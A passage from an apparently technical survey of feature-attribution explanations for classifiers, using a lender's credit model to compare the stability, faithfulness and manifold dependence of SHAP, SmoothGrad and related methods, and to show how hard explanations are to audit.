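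They use a version of SHAP that sets missing features to zero. The SHAP value of feature i is then a weighted average of differences between the score with feature i and the score without it.

Now compare the SHAP values of x and x′. Setting the same features of both inputs to zero cannot move the inputs further apart, so if L is the Lipschitz constant, each of the two scores differs between x and x′ by at most L · d(x, x′). Their difference, and hence the weighted average, can change by at most twice that:

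|e_i(x) − e_i(x′)| ≤ 2L · d(x, x′).

If the SHAP value of each of the d features changes by at most 2L · d(x, x′), the straight-line distance between the two lists of SHAP values is at most 2√d · L · d(x, x′).

The lender's model has two features and L = √5, so the limit is 6.3 times the distance between two applicants. The true maximum is 2. For a CIFAR-10 image, the factor 2√d is 111 before we multiply by L, so the guarantee is too loose to be much use for an ordinary image classifier.

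The same limit holds for methods that remove one feature at a time, such as occlusion, and RISE has a limit half as large. If the Lipschitz inequality holds only with some probability, the theorem gives a lower bound on astuteness instead. For SHAP, this version of the theorem also requires the model to be smooth at inputs with features set to zero, which may look nothing like the data.

Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with a strong, weak or no constraint on its Lipschitz constant. With a stronger constraint, astuteness reached 1 at a smaller λ for SHAP, RISE and CXPlain (which estimates the effect of removing single features). They also compared measured astuteness with the predicted lower bound for 84 combinations of dataset, classifier and explainer. The measured value exceeded the bound on average in every combination, by 0.003 to 0.761. Khan and colleagues acknowledge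 that the bound could be tighter.

Some methods can give unstable explanations even when the model is perfectly smooth. LIME, for example, often sorts numerical features into bins. Two inputs in the same bins then get the same explanation, but two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge may get very different ones.

### Uncertainty near a bent boundary

A user who receives one explanation cannot tell whether it would also suit a similar case. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, estimate this from the shape of the decision boundary. They measure the distance between two boundary points m and m′ along the boundary itself, and with their default setting the similarity of the two points is

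exp(−d(m, m′)).

On the lender's boundary, the points (0.5, 0.5) and (0.65, 0.5) are 0.15 apart in a straight line. The route along the boundary, down one arm of the V and up the other, is 0.25 long. Their similarity is therefore 0.78, compared with 0.86 if a straight boundary connected them.

Most inputs are not on the boundary, so Hill and colleagues compare two inputs by averaging the similarity over pairs of boundary points, giving more weight to points near each input. They prove that bending a flat piece of the boundary lowers this average for every pair of inputs. A Gaussian process, a method for predicting a value from known values at similar inputs, then predicts the explanation and gives the variance of its prediction. When the boundary is very bent, the known explanations provide less information and the variance is higher. The method can add a separate term for the random error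 of an explainer that relies on sampling.

Hill and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty fell when they made models simpler. On a German credit dataset, a stronger penalty on tree size reduced average uncertainty from 2.67 to 0.25. BayesSHAP's estimate, which comes from the uncertainty in fitting the explanation, stayed at about 0.02. On CIFAR-10, stronger penalties reduced the boundary-based estimate only from 0.029 to 0.028. The method depends on sampling the boundary well, which is difficult with many features. It also uses only the boundary, so it could miss a sharp bend in the score elsewhere.

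An explanation can be correct even when its uncertainty is high. The gradient at (0.59, 0.40) is exactly right, although the bend is only 0.01 away. The high uncertainty means that the explanation may not apply to someone else.

### When a correct explanation should change

The applicants at (0.59, 0.40) and (0.61, 0.40) are 0.02 apart and their gradients differ by 3, a ratio of 150. If credit use rises by 0.005, the first applicant's score rises by 0.005 and the second's falls by 0.01. Any method that aims to report slopes must therefore give them very different explanations, because the same slope would be wrong for at least one of them.

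*ExSum* (2022) makes the same point with a decision tree that first splits on whether a feature is above 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. *ExSum* concludes that stability generally conflicts with correctness, but argues that stability is still desirable because people find it hard to learn general patterns from a model that behaves erratically.

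A method can also be perfectly stable by giving every input the same explanation. Yeh and colleagues note that an explanation that never changes has a max-sensitivity of zero. For example, guided backpropagation gives all of the lender's applicants the explanation (1, 1), which is wrong for the 40% whose credit use is above 0.6.

Results from Khan and colleagues also suggest that stability is a poor guide to faithfulness. They compared SHAP and LIME on four datasets with two models each, and reported a faithfulness score based on how much perturbing the features ranked as important changes the prediction. The method with higher astuteness, their measure of stability, had the higher faithfulness score in two of the eight comparisons and the lower one in five, with one tie. SHAP and LIME values have different scales, which may have affected which method counted as more astute.

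Similar inputs should get similar explanations when the explanations describe the effect of a fixed-size change. If both applicants' credit use rose by 0.2, the first applicant's score would fall by 0.37 and the second's by 0.40. These effects are close because the score is continuous. For a fixed step I, the difference between s(x + I) and s(x) can change by at most 2L · d(x, x′) between two inputs. If the two gradients are used to predict the effect of a 0.2 step, they give +0.20 and −0.40, which are so far apart that at least one must be wrong.

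Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if an explanation changes much more than the score does around some input, its infidelity must be large at some nearby point. Instability is therefore evidence against an explanation of how the score responds to input changes of a certain size, but not against an explanation of the slope at one point.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also say that the answer depends on what the explanation is for. They think that someone debugging a model may need to see every influence on the output, including unstable ones. Someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the features that the model uses consistently, and they argue that explanations may then need to be even more stable than the model. Such an explanation leaves out part of what the model does, and a user should know that.

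### Smoothing the explanation

Averaging explanations over noisy copies of an input, as SmoothGrad does, makes them more stable. According to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), the limit on how fast a SmoothGrad explanation can change as the input changes is proportional to the model's steepest gradient and inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. This limit does not depend on the number of features.

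The table shows the effect on the two applicants near the bend, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Applicant | True slope for credit use | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| (0.59, 0.40) | +1 | −0.38 |
| (0.61, 0.40) | −2 | −0.62 |
| Difference divided by distance | 150 | 12 |

Smoothing cuts the ratio by more than 90% but gives the first applicant a slope with the wrong sign. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that averaging explanations over a region in this way can drastically reduce faithfulness.

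Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing improved both stability and faithfulness. On MNIST, SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They also proved that smoothing lowers infidelity when, roughly, the explanation varies much more than the model's score and its errors at neighbouring inputs cancel out.

The size of the changes in the test explains how both results can be true. Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity on MNIST with large changes, which replaced the whole image with a noisy baseline. A gradient at one point has little chance of predicting their effect. For the applicant at (0.59, 0.40), we can compare the two explanations on steps of different sizes, with increases and decreases in credit use equally likely:

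| Step in credit use | Infidelity of the gradient | Infidelity of SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 0.162 | 0.081 |

SmoothGrad halves the infidelity for large steps but adds an error for small ones. Its advantage at 0.2 is modest because it still predicts that lower credit use would raise this applicant's score, when it would actually reduce the score.

Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the explanation by replacing ReLU with softplus when computing it, instead of adding noise. They leave the network that makes the predictions unchanged. For a network with one layer, they prove that this is the same as SmoothGrad with a bell-shaped noise distribution close to the normal one. The result applies to the lender's model because its only bend comes from a single neuron. A softplus β of about 17 matches a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and gives the first applicant a slope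 of −0.37 instead of −0.38. In deeper networks, the two methods gave similar-looking maps, but softplus needed only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needed one for every noisy copy. Both methods made explanations harder to manipulate.

In both cases, the explanation is the exact gradient of a smoother model that nobody uses to make decisions. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input, which gives the gradient of the model's average score over those copies.

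### Using a smoother model

The lender could remove this mismatch by using the averaged score to make decisions as well as to explain them. The explanation (−0.38, 1) would then be correct at (0.59, 0.40), and the ratio between the two applicants would still be 12. But some decisions would change, because averaging rounds the bottom tip of the V. The lowest income that could be approved would rise from 0.40 to about 0.51, and the lender would refuse an extra 1.5% of applicants.

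*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) was an early attempt to build stability into the model. Its networks produce explanations as part of each prediction, and these were consistently more stable than the post-hoc explanations in the comparison. Later work has mostly kept ordinary networks and post-hoc explanations but changed how the networks are trained.

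Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a blurring step inside the network. During both training and use, this step blurs the feature maps after an early layer and adds the result to the original maps. The table shows results for gradient explanations on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). Output instability measures how much an explanation changes relative to the change in the network's outputs, so lower is better. ROAD tests faithfulness by removing pixels, and higher is better.

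| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Output instability | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 2.54 | 0.24 |
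| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 2.77 | 0.19 |

When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, adversarial training made the maps more similar to the originals, and blurring made them more similar still. This fits Paiton and colleagues' finding that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary. But output instability, the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the model's output, got worse. This may be because an adversarially trained network's outputs change less under noise, which can raise the ratio even if the explanations change no more than before.

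Blurring restored only part of the lost stability, although Bhusal and colleagues describe the stability as restored. It recovered about two thirds of the loss on Fashion-MNIST, most of it on ImageNette and almost none on CIFAR-10. With blurring, faithfulness did not fall for the gradient, but the ROAD score for Integrated Gradients fell slightly on two of the three datasets. These comparisons are between different networks, which may react differently to missing pixels. The largest drawback was the drop in accuracy, which was about 10 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and almost 30 on ImageNette.

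They also showed the gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 with maps from ordinary training, 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. These ratings measure plausibility, and the students put more trust in the least accurate kinds of network.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) report in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that raising the learning rate is enough to make explanations more stable, with no loss of accuracy. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Large steps tend to move the model out of solutions where a small change in the weights would greatly increase the error, so training ends in flatter ones. Under idealised assumptions about training, Mehrpanah and colleagues prove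 that flatter solutions also have lower curvature with respect to the input.

Sensitivity here is the largest change in the gradient's direction that a small change in the image could cause, with a penalty if the network's output also changed. The table gives averages on ImageNette for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

| Training | ResNet accuracy | ResNet sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
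|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on steep gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Softer activation, before training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softer activation, after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The penalty did about as well as the larger learning rate, but training with it took about four times as long. Stability can be misleading on its own. The ResNet in the last row had the most stable explanations, but its 10% accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes.

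A larger learning rate may have improved accuracy partly because the baseline was poorly tuned. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, and their ordinary ResNet reached 77% on ImageNette, while the ordinary network of Bhusal and colleagues reached 96.3%. The sensitivity figures also vary widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the ordinary ResNet. The main comparison covers stability, accuracy and training compute but not faithfulness, so it does not show whether the more stable gradients better predict the effect of larger changes.

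The benefit often did not extend to attention maps, another common way to explain transformers. These maps show how much weight the network gives to each part of an image, and the weights must add up to 1. A larger learning rate tends to concentrate the weight on fewer parts, and a concentrated map can change more when the weight moves elsewhere. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the requirement that the weights add up to 1, a larger learning rate made attention maps more stable too, though the effect depended on the activation function. The change also prevents reuse of the parameters of existing pretrained transformers.

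## How behaviour away from the data enters explanations

Many explanation methods run the model on inputs that nobody will submit. For example, SmoothGrad adds noise to a photograph, and SHAP combines one applicant's income with another's credit use. A gradient can be computed on a real input, but it still describes what would happen if one feature changed and the others stayed fixed, which may never occur in practice. Training data do little to constrain the model's output in such cases.

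### The data manifold

The data manifold, where realistic inputs lie, is usually a small part of the input space. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. Slanting a handwritten 3 or thickening its stroke gives another realistic 3, but most other changes to the pixels produce something nobody would write. The manifold's dimension is the number of independent ways to move within it. At each input, the directions of small moves that stay on the manifold form the tangent space. Directions at right angles to the tangent space lead off the manifold.

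Suppose that at one of the lender's branches every applicant's credit use equals their income, and the applicants are spread evenly along the diagonal of the square. The diagonal is the data manifold. Its only tangent direction is (1, 1), in which both features rise together. The direction (1, −1) leads off the manifold.

A linear score, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + c, shows why training leaves the second direction free. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the model's error times the value of that feature. Here the two features are always equal, so every step adds the same amount to both weights. The data determine the sum of the weights, but their difference keeps its random starting value. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) similarly argues that in the hidden layers of deep networks, the response to changes off the manifold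 comes mostly from the random starting weights.

### One set of decisions, many explanations

Adding k(x1 − x2) to the lender's original score, where k is any number, changes no score or decision at this branch, because the term is zero for every applicant there. No test on real applicants can therefore reveal k. The lender refuses one of these applicants, q, who is at (0.45, 0.45) and has a score of −0.1. The table gives explanations of that refusal for three values of k, with credit use first in each pair.

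| Explanation for q | k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (0, 0.90) | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.90, 0) |
| SHAP | (0.24, −0.10) | (0.19, −0.05) | (0.14, 0) |
| Nearest boundary point | (0.45, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.45) |

In general the gradient is (1 + k, 1 − k). If k = 1, income has no effect on q's score, and if k = −1, small changes in credit use have no effect on it. The SHAP values are 0.19 − 0.05k for credit use and −0.05 + 0.05k for income, because q is 0.05 below the average on both features and the extra term counts them with opposite signs.

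The data determine the total of the values in each explanation, but not how that total is divided between the features. The two gradient entries always add up to 2, the rate at which the score rises when both features rise together. The SHAP values always add up to 0.14, the difference between q's score and the average score of −0.24.

Integrated Gradients attributions vary with k even though the path from (0, 0) to q never leaves the diagonal. At each point on the path, the method uses the slope for each feature separately, and changing one feature alone moves the input off the diagonal. Martino and Tschiatschek mention a variant that follows a learned data manifold to avoid areas where gradients behave badly. This variant would not help here, because the straight path already lies on the manifold.

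Each explanation in the table is faithful to its own classifier. If k = 1, raising q's income alone leaves the score unchanged. But a lender that retrained from a different random start could make the same decisions about real applicants and give q a different reason. The data don't fully determine the explanation, and a dishonest provider could exploit this to make an unfair classifier look fair.

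Two features that nearly match leave almost as much freedom as two that always match. If credit use and income differed by at most 0.01, setting k to 1 would change no score by more than 0.01 and would leave nearly all decisions the same.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a general version. Suppose the data lie on a smooth manifold of dimension d in a space with D features. For any classifier with bounded gradients and any target explanation, there is a second classifier that gives the same output everywhere on the manifold and has a gradient close to the target. With suitable scaling, the mean squared difference between this gradient and the target is at most d/D. This is possible because the outputs on the manifold determine the gradient in only d directions, leaving the other D − d free. For images with 1,024 pixels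 on a manifold of dimension 10, d/D is about 0.01.

The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) warns that a trained network's off-manifold behaviour is not arbitrary, because the network's capacity, the training procedure and any regularisation restrict it. In its experiments, this part of the network's response was highly informative. In the linear example, a penalty on large weights would gradually remove the leftover difference between the classifiers.

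Explanations of classifiers with more than two labels have another ambiguity, which does not depend on a manifold. Adding the same function of the input to every label's score changes the gradient of each score but leaves all predictions and probabilities the same. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of standard classifiers can change arbitrarily without affecting loss or accuracy. Explaining the difference between two labels' scores removes this ambiguity because the added function cancels.

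### Two ways to fill in missing features

There are two ways to define SHAP's v(S), the average score when only the features in a set S are known:

marginal: v(S) = E[s(x_S, X_rest)],

conditional: v(S) = E[s(X) | X_S = x_S].

The marginal version, also called interventional, fills in the missing features with values from random applicants. All the lender's SHAP values so far use this version. The conditional version averages only over applicants who share the known values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent, as they are when applicants are spread evenly over the whole square.

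To find the marginal value when only q's credit use is known, we combine 0.45 with incomes from the whole diagonal, including 0.95, although no applicant has that combination. For the conditional value, we use only applicants with a credit use of 0.45, who all have an income of 0.45 and a score of −0.1. Knowing either feature therefore accounts for the whole gap of 0.14, and learning the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 0.07, whatever k is.

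This removes the ambiguity, but it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. When k = 1, the score is 2·x1 − 1 − 3·max(0, x1 − 0.6), which doesn't contain income. The marginal values are then 0.14 for x1 and 0 for income, while the conditional values still give income half the credit.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to make a causal argument for marginal values. However credit use and income are related in the world, the classifier accepts any pair of numbers, and its inputs cause its output. To measure the effect of one input, they argue, we should set its value and draw the others independently of it. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version is the right definition.

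The best argument for conditional values is that a model's output on impossible inputs may be meaningless. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal values evaluate a model on inputs unlike its training data. Conditional values also give the same explanation to any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. This matters for discrimination, because a model without sex as an input can behave exactly like one that uses it if the other features reveal a person's sex. Frye and colleagues compared two networks that predicted income from census data and agreed on 98.5% of cases. The marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero for one network, while the conditional values were similar for both.

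### Test cases for both sides

Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional values on artificial data with a known answer. Each normal case had 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest values. Marginal values did not do this for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often.

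An outlier detector is about the hardest case for marginal values. Combining features from two normal cases with different hidden values creates a real outlier, which the detector correctly flags. The marginal values therefore mix the reasons for the original outlier with the detector's responses to outliers that the method created.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes one case that favours marginal Shapley values and one that favours conditional ones. In the first, a linear model predicted whether borrowers would default. The researchers took each borrower's features in order of their Shapley values and replaced up to ten of them with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is its weight times its distance from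 the average, which is how much the score changes in this test. That change is still what a borrower needs to know, provided they can change one feature without changing the others.

In the second case, Chen and colleagues used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. Training the model with a different penalty also spread the credit, while keeping marginal values.

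They conclude that marginal values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data, so the choice depends on the application. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), however, finds serious problems with both. Marginal values require unrealistic inputs, and conditional values require a further model of how the features are related, which may be wrong.

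The marginal version is better for an applicant who wants to know what the lender's classifier does with income. An auditor looking for hidden discrimination has a reason to compute both, because a marginal value of zero for sex with a large conditional value would suggest that other features are acting as proxies for it. It wouldn't prove this, since a conditional value can come from correlation alone. When Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model that did not use body mass index, that feature still had nonzero conditional values because it was correlated with features such as waist size.

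In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose a compromise that fills in missing features independently, as in the marginal version, but discards any combination outside a chosen region of realistic inputs. The result does not depend on the model's behaviour outside that region, and they report that it is much less sensitive to correlations than other methods that stay on the manifold. When features are tightly linked, however, the method no longer provides a compromise. If we allow only a narrow band around the lender's diagonal, q again gets 0.07 for each feature, even when the classifier ignores income.

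The name "SHAP" can refer to either the conditional or the marginal version of the method. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most common software uses the marginal one.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the kind of Shapley value matters to the people who read the explanations. In 3,735 case reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, saw either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley values. None of the eight reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions. Compared with no explanation, conditional values raised the odds of a more confident answer by 58%. Marginal values raised them by 11%, which is within the margin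 of error.

### Gradients that lie along the manifold

For photographs, most directions lead off the manifold, so a gradient map may consist largely of off-manifold behaviour. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that attributions are more meaningful the more closely they align with the tangent space. They split an attribution E into a part inside the tangent space and a part at right angles to it, and measure

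fraction in tangent space = ‖E_tangent‖ / ‖E‖.

For q, the fraction is 1/√(1 + k²), which is 1 when k = 0 and about 0.71 when k = 1. A random list of numbers has a fraction of about √(d/D), and other fractions are hard to interpret without this baseline.

The manifold of real photographs is unknown, so Bordt and colleagues trained a network to generate images of digits from ten numbers. These images have a known manifold of dimension 10 in a space of 1,024 pixels. A random attribution would have a fraction of about 0.10 of its length along the manifold. An ordinary classifier's gradient averaged 0.31, and gradient × input averaged 0.40. With adversarial training, the gradient reached 0.68. Since the squared lengths of the parts along and off the manifold add up to the total squared length, a fraction of 0.31 means that about 90% of the gradient's squared length was off the manifold.

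People preferred the better-aligned maps. When asked which map highlighted the object better in 300 comparisons on CIFAR-10, participants chose gradient × input 217 times and the gradient 36 times. On digits, they judged the part of the map inside the tangent space more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the part outside it.

High accuracy does not guarantee that a model's gradients align with the tangent space of the data. Bordt and colleagues constructed a task in which a classifier makes no errors on new data, yet its gradient lies in the tangent space for about half of the inputs and is perpendicular to it for the rest. In their digit experiment, alignment rose quickly early in training and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely, but adversarial training prevented the decline.

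### Why robust models have readable gradients

Robust classifiers, whose output changes little when someone slightly alters the input, often have gradients that outline the object in the image. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, trace this to robustness off the manifold. If u is random noise and u_off is the part of it that leads off the manifold, they measure

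ρ = E[(s(x + u_off) − s(x))²] / E[(s(x + u) − s(x))²].

A small ρ means that off-manifold noise causes little of the change in the score. For very small noise, the score changes by about g·u, where g is the gradient. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, the numerator is then σ²·‖g_off‖² and the denominator σ²·‖g‖², so

ρ = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

This is also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. So, at least for small noise, a model is insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold.

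Srinivas and colleagues suggest why robust training affects off-manifold directions most, even though it does not target them. A penalty on steep gradients applies equally in every direction, but the classifier needs some slope along the manifold to separate the labels. Reducing that slope lowers accuracy, while reducing the slope off the manifold does not. At q, the gradient is shortest when k = 0, which is also when it lies exactly along the diagonal.

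Experiments by Srinivas and colleagues on CIFAR-10 fit this account. With little regularisation, networks reacted more to off-manifold noise than to noise along the manifold. Stronger regularisation first reduced the reaction to off-manifold noise, while the reaction to noise along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain point, both reactions fell and accuracy dropped sharply. The gradients were most readable at intermediate strength, where the networks were both accurate and robust off the manifold. The researchers have no rigorous proof that robust training must produce this pattern.

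Even a gradient along the data manifold can highlight irrelevant things, since the background of a cat photograph can change while the photograph stays realistic. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the signal, the part of an image related to its label, from distractors, and prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier follows only the signal. When they added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of digits, an ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. But in tasks with many varied classes, the background may help to predict the label. The best classifier's gradient could then cover the whole image and be hard to read.

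Later work has extended the link between robustness and readable gradients. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports more focused gradients in networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) finds that the set of images a network assigns to a concept has fewer dimensions in more robust networks. Most of these images look like noise to a person. Bhusal and colleagues confirm that adversarial training concentrates saliency maps on fewer pixels. But the benefit may be limited to images. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), robust features in other kinds of data often do not match patterns that people can recognise, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful there.

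### Whether readable means faithful

A noisy gradient from an ordinary network and a readable gradient from a robust one each correctly give the slope of their network's output. They look different because the networks differ, and the noisy one may accurately show that its network responds to patterns no person would notice. Bordt and colleagues accept that a model may respond strongly in off-manifold directions, but they do not count an attribution in those directions as an explanation. Their requirement concerns what people can understand, so it is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

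Anders and colleagues suggest changing the explanation instead of the model, by projecting attributions onto the tangent space, which makes them much harder to manipulate. For q, the projected gradient is (1, 1) for every k, which correctly describes what happens when credit use and income rise together. However, if k = 1 and q raises income alone, the projected gradient predicts a higher score, but the score does not rise. Someone who expects inputs to stay on the manifold can use the projection, but an applicant who can change one feature alone needs the full gradient, as does an engineer looking for adversarial examples, which may well lie off the manifold.

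An explanation can also align with the tangent space without depending on the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random attribution from the tangent space looks structured but would fail a randomisation test. On their digit images, ranking pixels by the tangent space alone, without a classifier, scored better on ROAR than every explanation method they tested. This supports the earlier objection that ROAR partly measures which features matter in the dataset. In experiments where models could rely on a misleading shortcut, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* found that more plausible explanations did not imply less reliance on the shortcut, nor did better behaviour imply more plausible explanations.

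Robust training may still make gradients more useful, for a reason unrelated to how they look. If the score's slope is limited and changes slowly, knowing the gradient at one input narrows down how the model can behave at others. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative in this sense for models with low gradients and curvature, but not for differentiable models in general. They also prove that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Their theorems cover tabular data. They see a connection with the readable gradients of robust image classifiers but leave it to future work.

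## What trust in an explanation requires beyond faithfulness

The lender can check its explanations before sending them out, but applicant p receives only one decision and one explanation and cannot tell whether they match the classifier. Anyone who relies on an explanation needs a way to check it. Even an explanation that matches the classifier may be a poor guide to borrowers, because the classifier may be wrong about who repays loans. Learning about borrowers from an explanation therefore also requires the classifier to be right about them.

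### What an outside auditor can check

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether outsiders could check explanations by pooling the ones they receive. Their auditor, who could be a regulator or a group of applicants, sees a random sample of n inputs, the model's label for each, and each explanation's region and simple classifier. The auditor cannot choose the inputs or inspect the model, and tries to estimate the explainability loss, which is the share of inputs whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ.

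To test one explanation, the auditor needs other sampled inputs that fall in its region. If the region has a local mass of λ, a sample of n inputs contains about nλ of them, so the auditor needs about k/λ inputs to get k test points. If the explanation is right about all of 30 test points, the auditor can be 95% confident that the explanation's local loss is below about 10%.

| Region | Local mass | Sample needed for 30 test points |
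|---|---|---|
| Income at most 0.4 | 40% | 75 |
| Circle around p with no approvals | 1.6% | 1,900 |
| Any region with 1% of inputs | 1% | 3,000 |
| Linear explanation on the three spheres, 20 features | at most 1 in 1.2 billion | at least 35 billion |

The last sample is more than four times the number of people alive.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no clever method avoids this problem in general. Let λ now be the smallest local mass of any explanation, ε₁ the relative error that the auditor allows in the threshold γ, and ε₂ the error allowed in the final share. Their own auditing method splits the sample in two and uses one part to test the explanations in the other. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs at most about

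1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

inputs. The first term is the usual cost of estimating a share from a sample. The second is the number of test points needed in each region, divided by λ.

The lower bound covers every possible auditor and almost any data distribution. If ε is the larger of the two tolerances, there is always some classifier and some set of anchor-like explanations for which an auditor with fewer than about

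1/(ε · λ^(1−cε))

inputs gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, where c is a constant. For small ε the exponent is close to 1, so both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

An auditor with only one test point per region cannot reliably estimate the explainability loss, even by combining results from many regions. Suppose one provider's explanations all have a local loss of 0.2, while half of another's have a loss of 0 and half a loss of 0.4. With γ = 0.3, the explainability loss is 0 for the first provider and 0.5 for the second. With one test point per explanation, the auditor would see 20% disagreement for both. A second test point would help tell them apart, because both points would disagree for 4% of the first provider's explanations and 8% of the second's. The proof relies on harder cases, in which the auditor learns nothing useful until a region contains about 1/ε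 test points.

The lower bound describes the worst case, and some explanations with small regions may be easier to audit. The upper bound can also be pessimistic, because a few unusually small regions determine λ even if leaving them out would barely change the auditor's estimate. But neither point makes auditing much easier if nearly all the regions are tiny, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect for photographs. They consider anchors auditable for tables with few features. But for images, the anchor method fills in the rest of the picture from other photographs, so hardly any realistic image falls in the region.

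If an auditor could submit inputs to the model, the number of queries needed would no longer depend on λ. For example, the auditor could invent 30 applicants with incomes of at most 0.4 and check that the lender refuses them all. The auditor would still have to generate inputs in the proportions in which they occur in the data, which is easy for the lender's two features but hard for photographs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that a third party with more access is the only way forward, but leave open what kind of access would be enough.

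### When the provider and the recipient want different things

Checking an explanation matters most when its provider has a reason to mislead. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such cases from cooperative ones. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get, whereas a bank that has refused a loan would rather give one that the customer cannot use to challenge the decision.

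A bank can influence an explanation without lying, because it can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact model and the reference data, and each choice can change the explanation. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt, Finck and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, so a bank could pick whichever one suited it.

Changing only the reference data can change the lender's explanation of why it refused p. The table gives p's SHAP values when we compare p with three groups of applicants.

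| Reference group | Credit use | Income |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Approved applicants | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Applicants with incomes up to 0.8 | +0.24 | 0 |

Income counts slightly against p in the first row, heavily in the second and not at all in the third. All three rows are correct. A lender that wanted to play down the role of income could use the third and truthfully say that it ran a standard method on real applicants.

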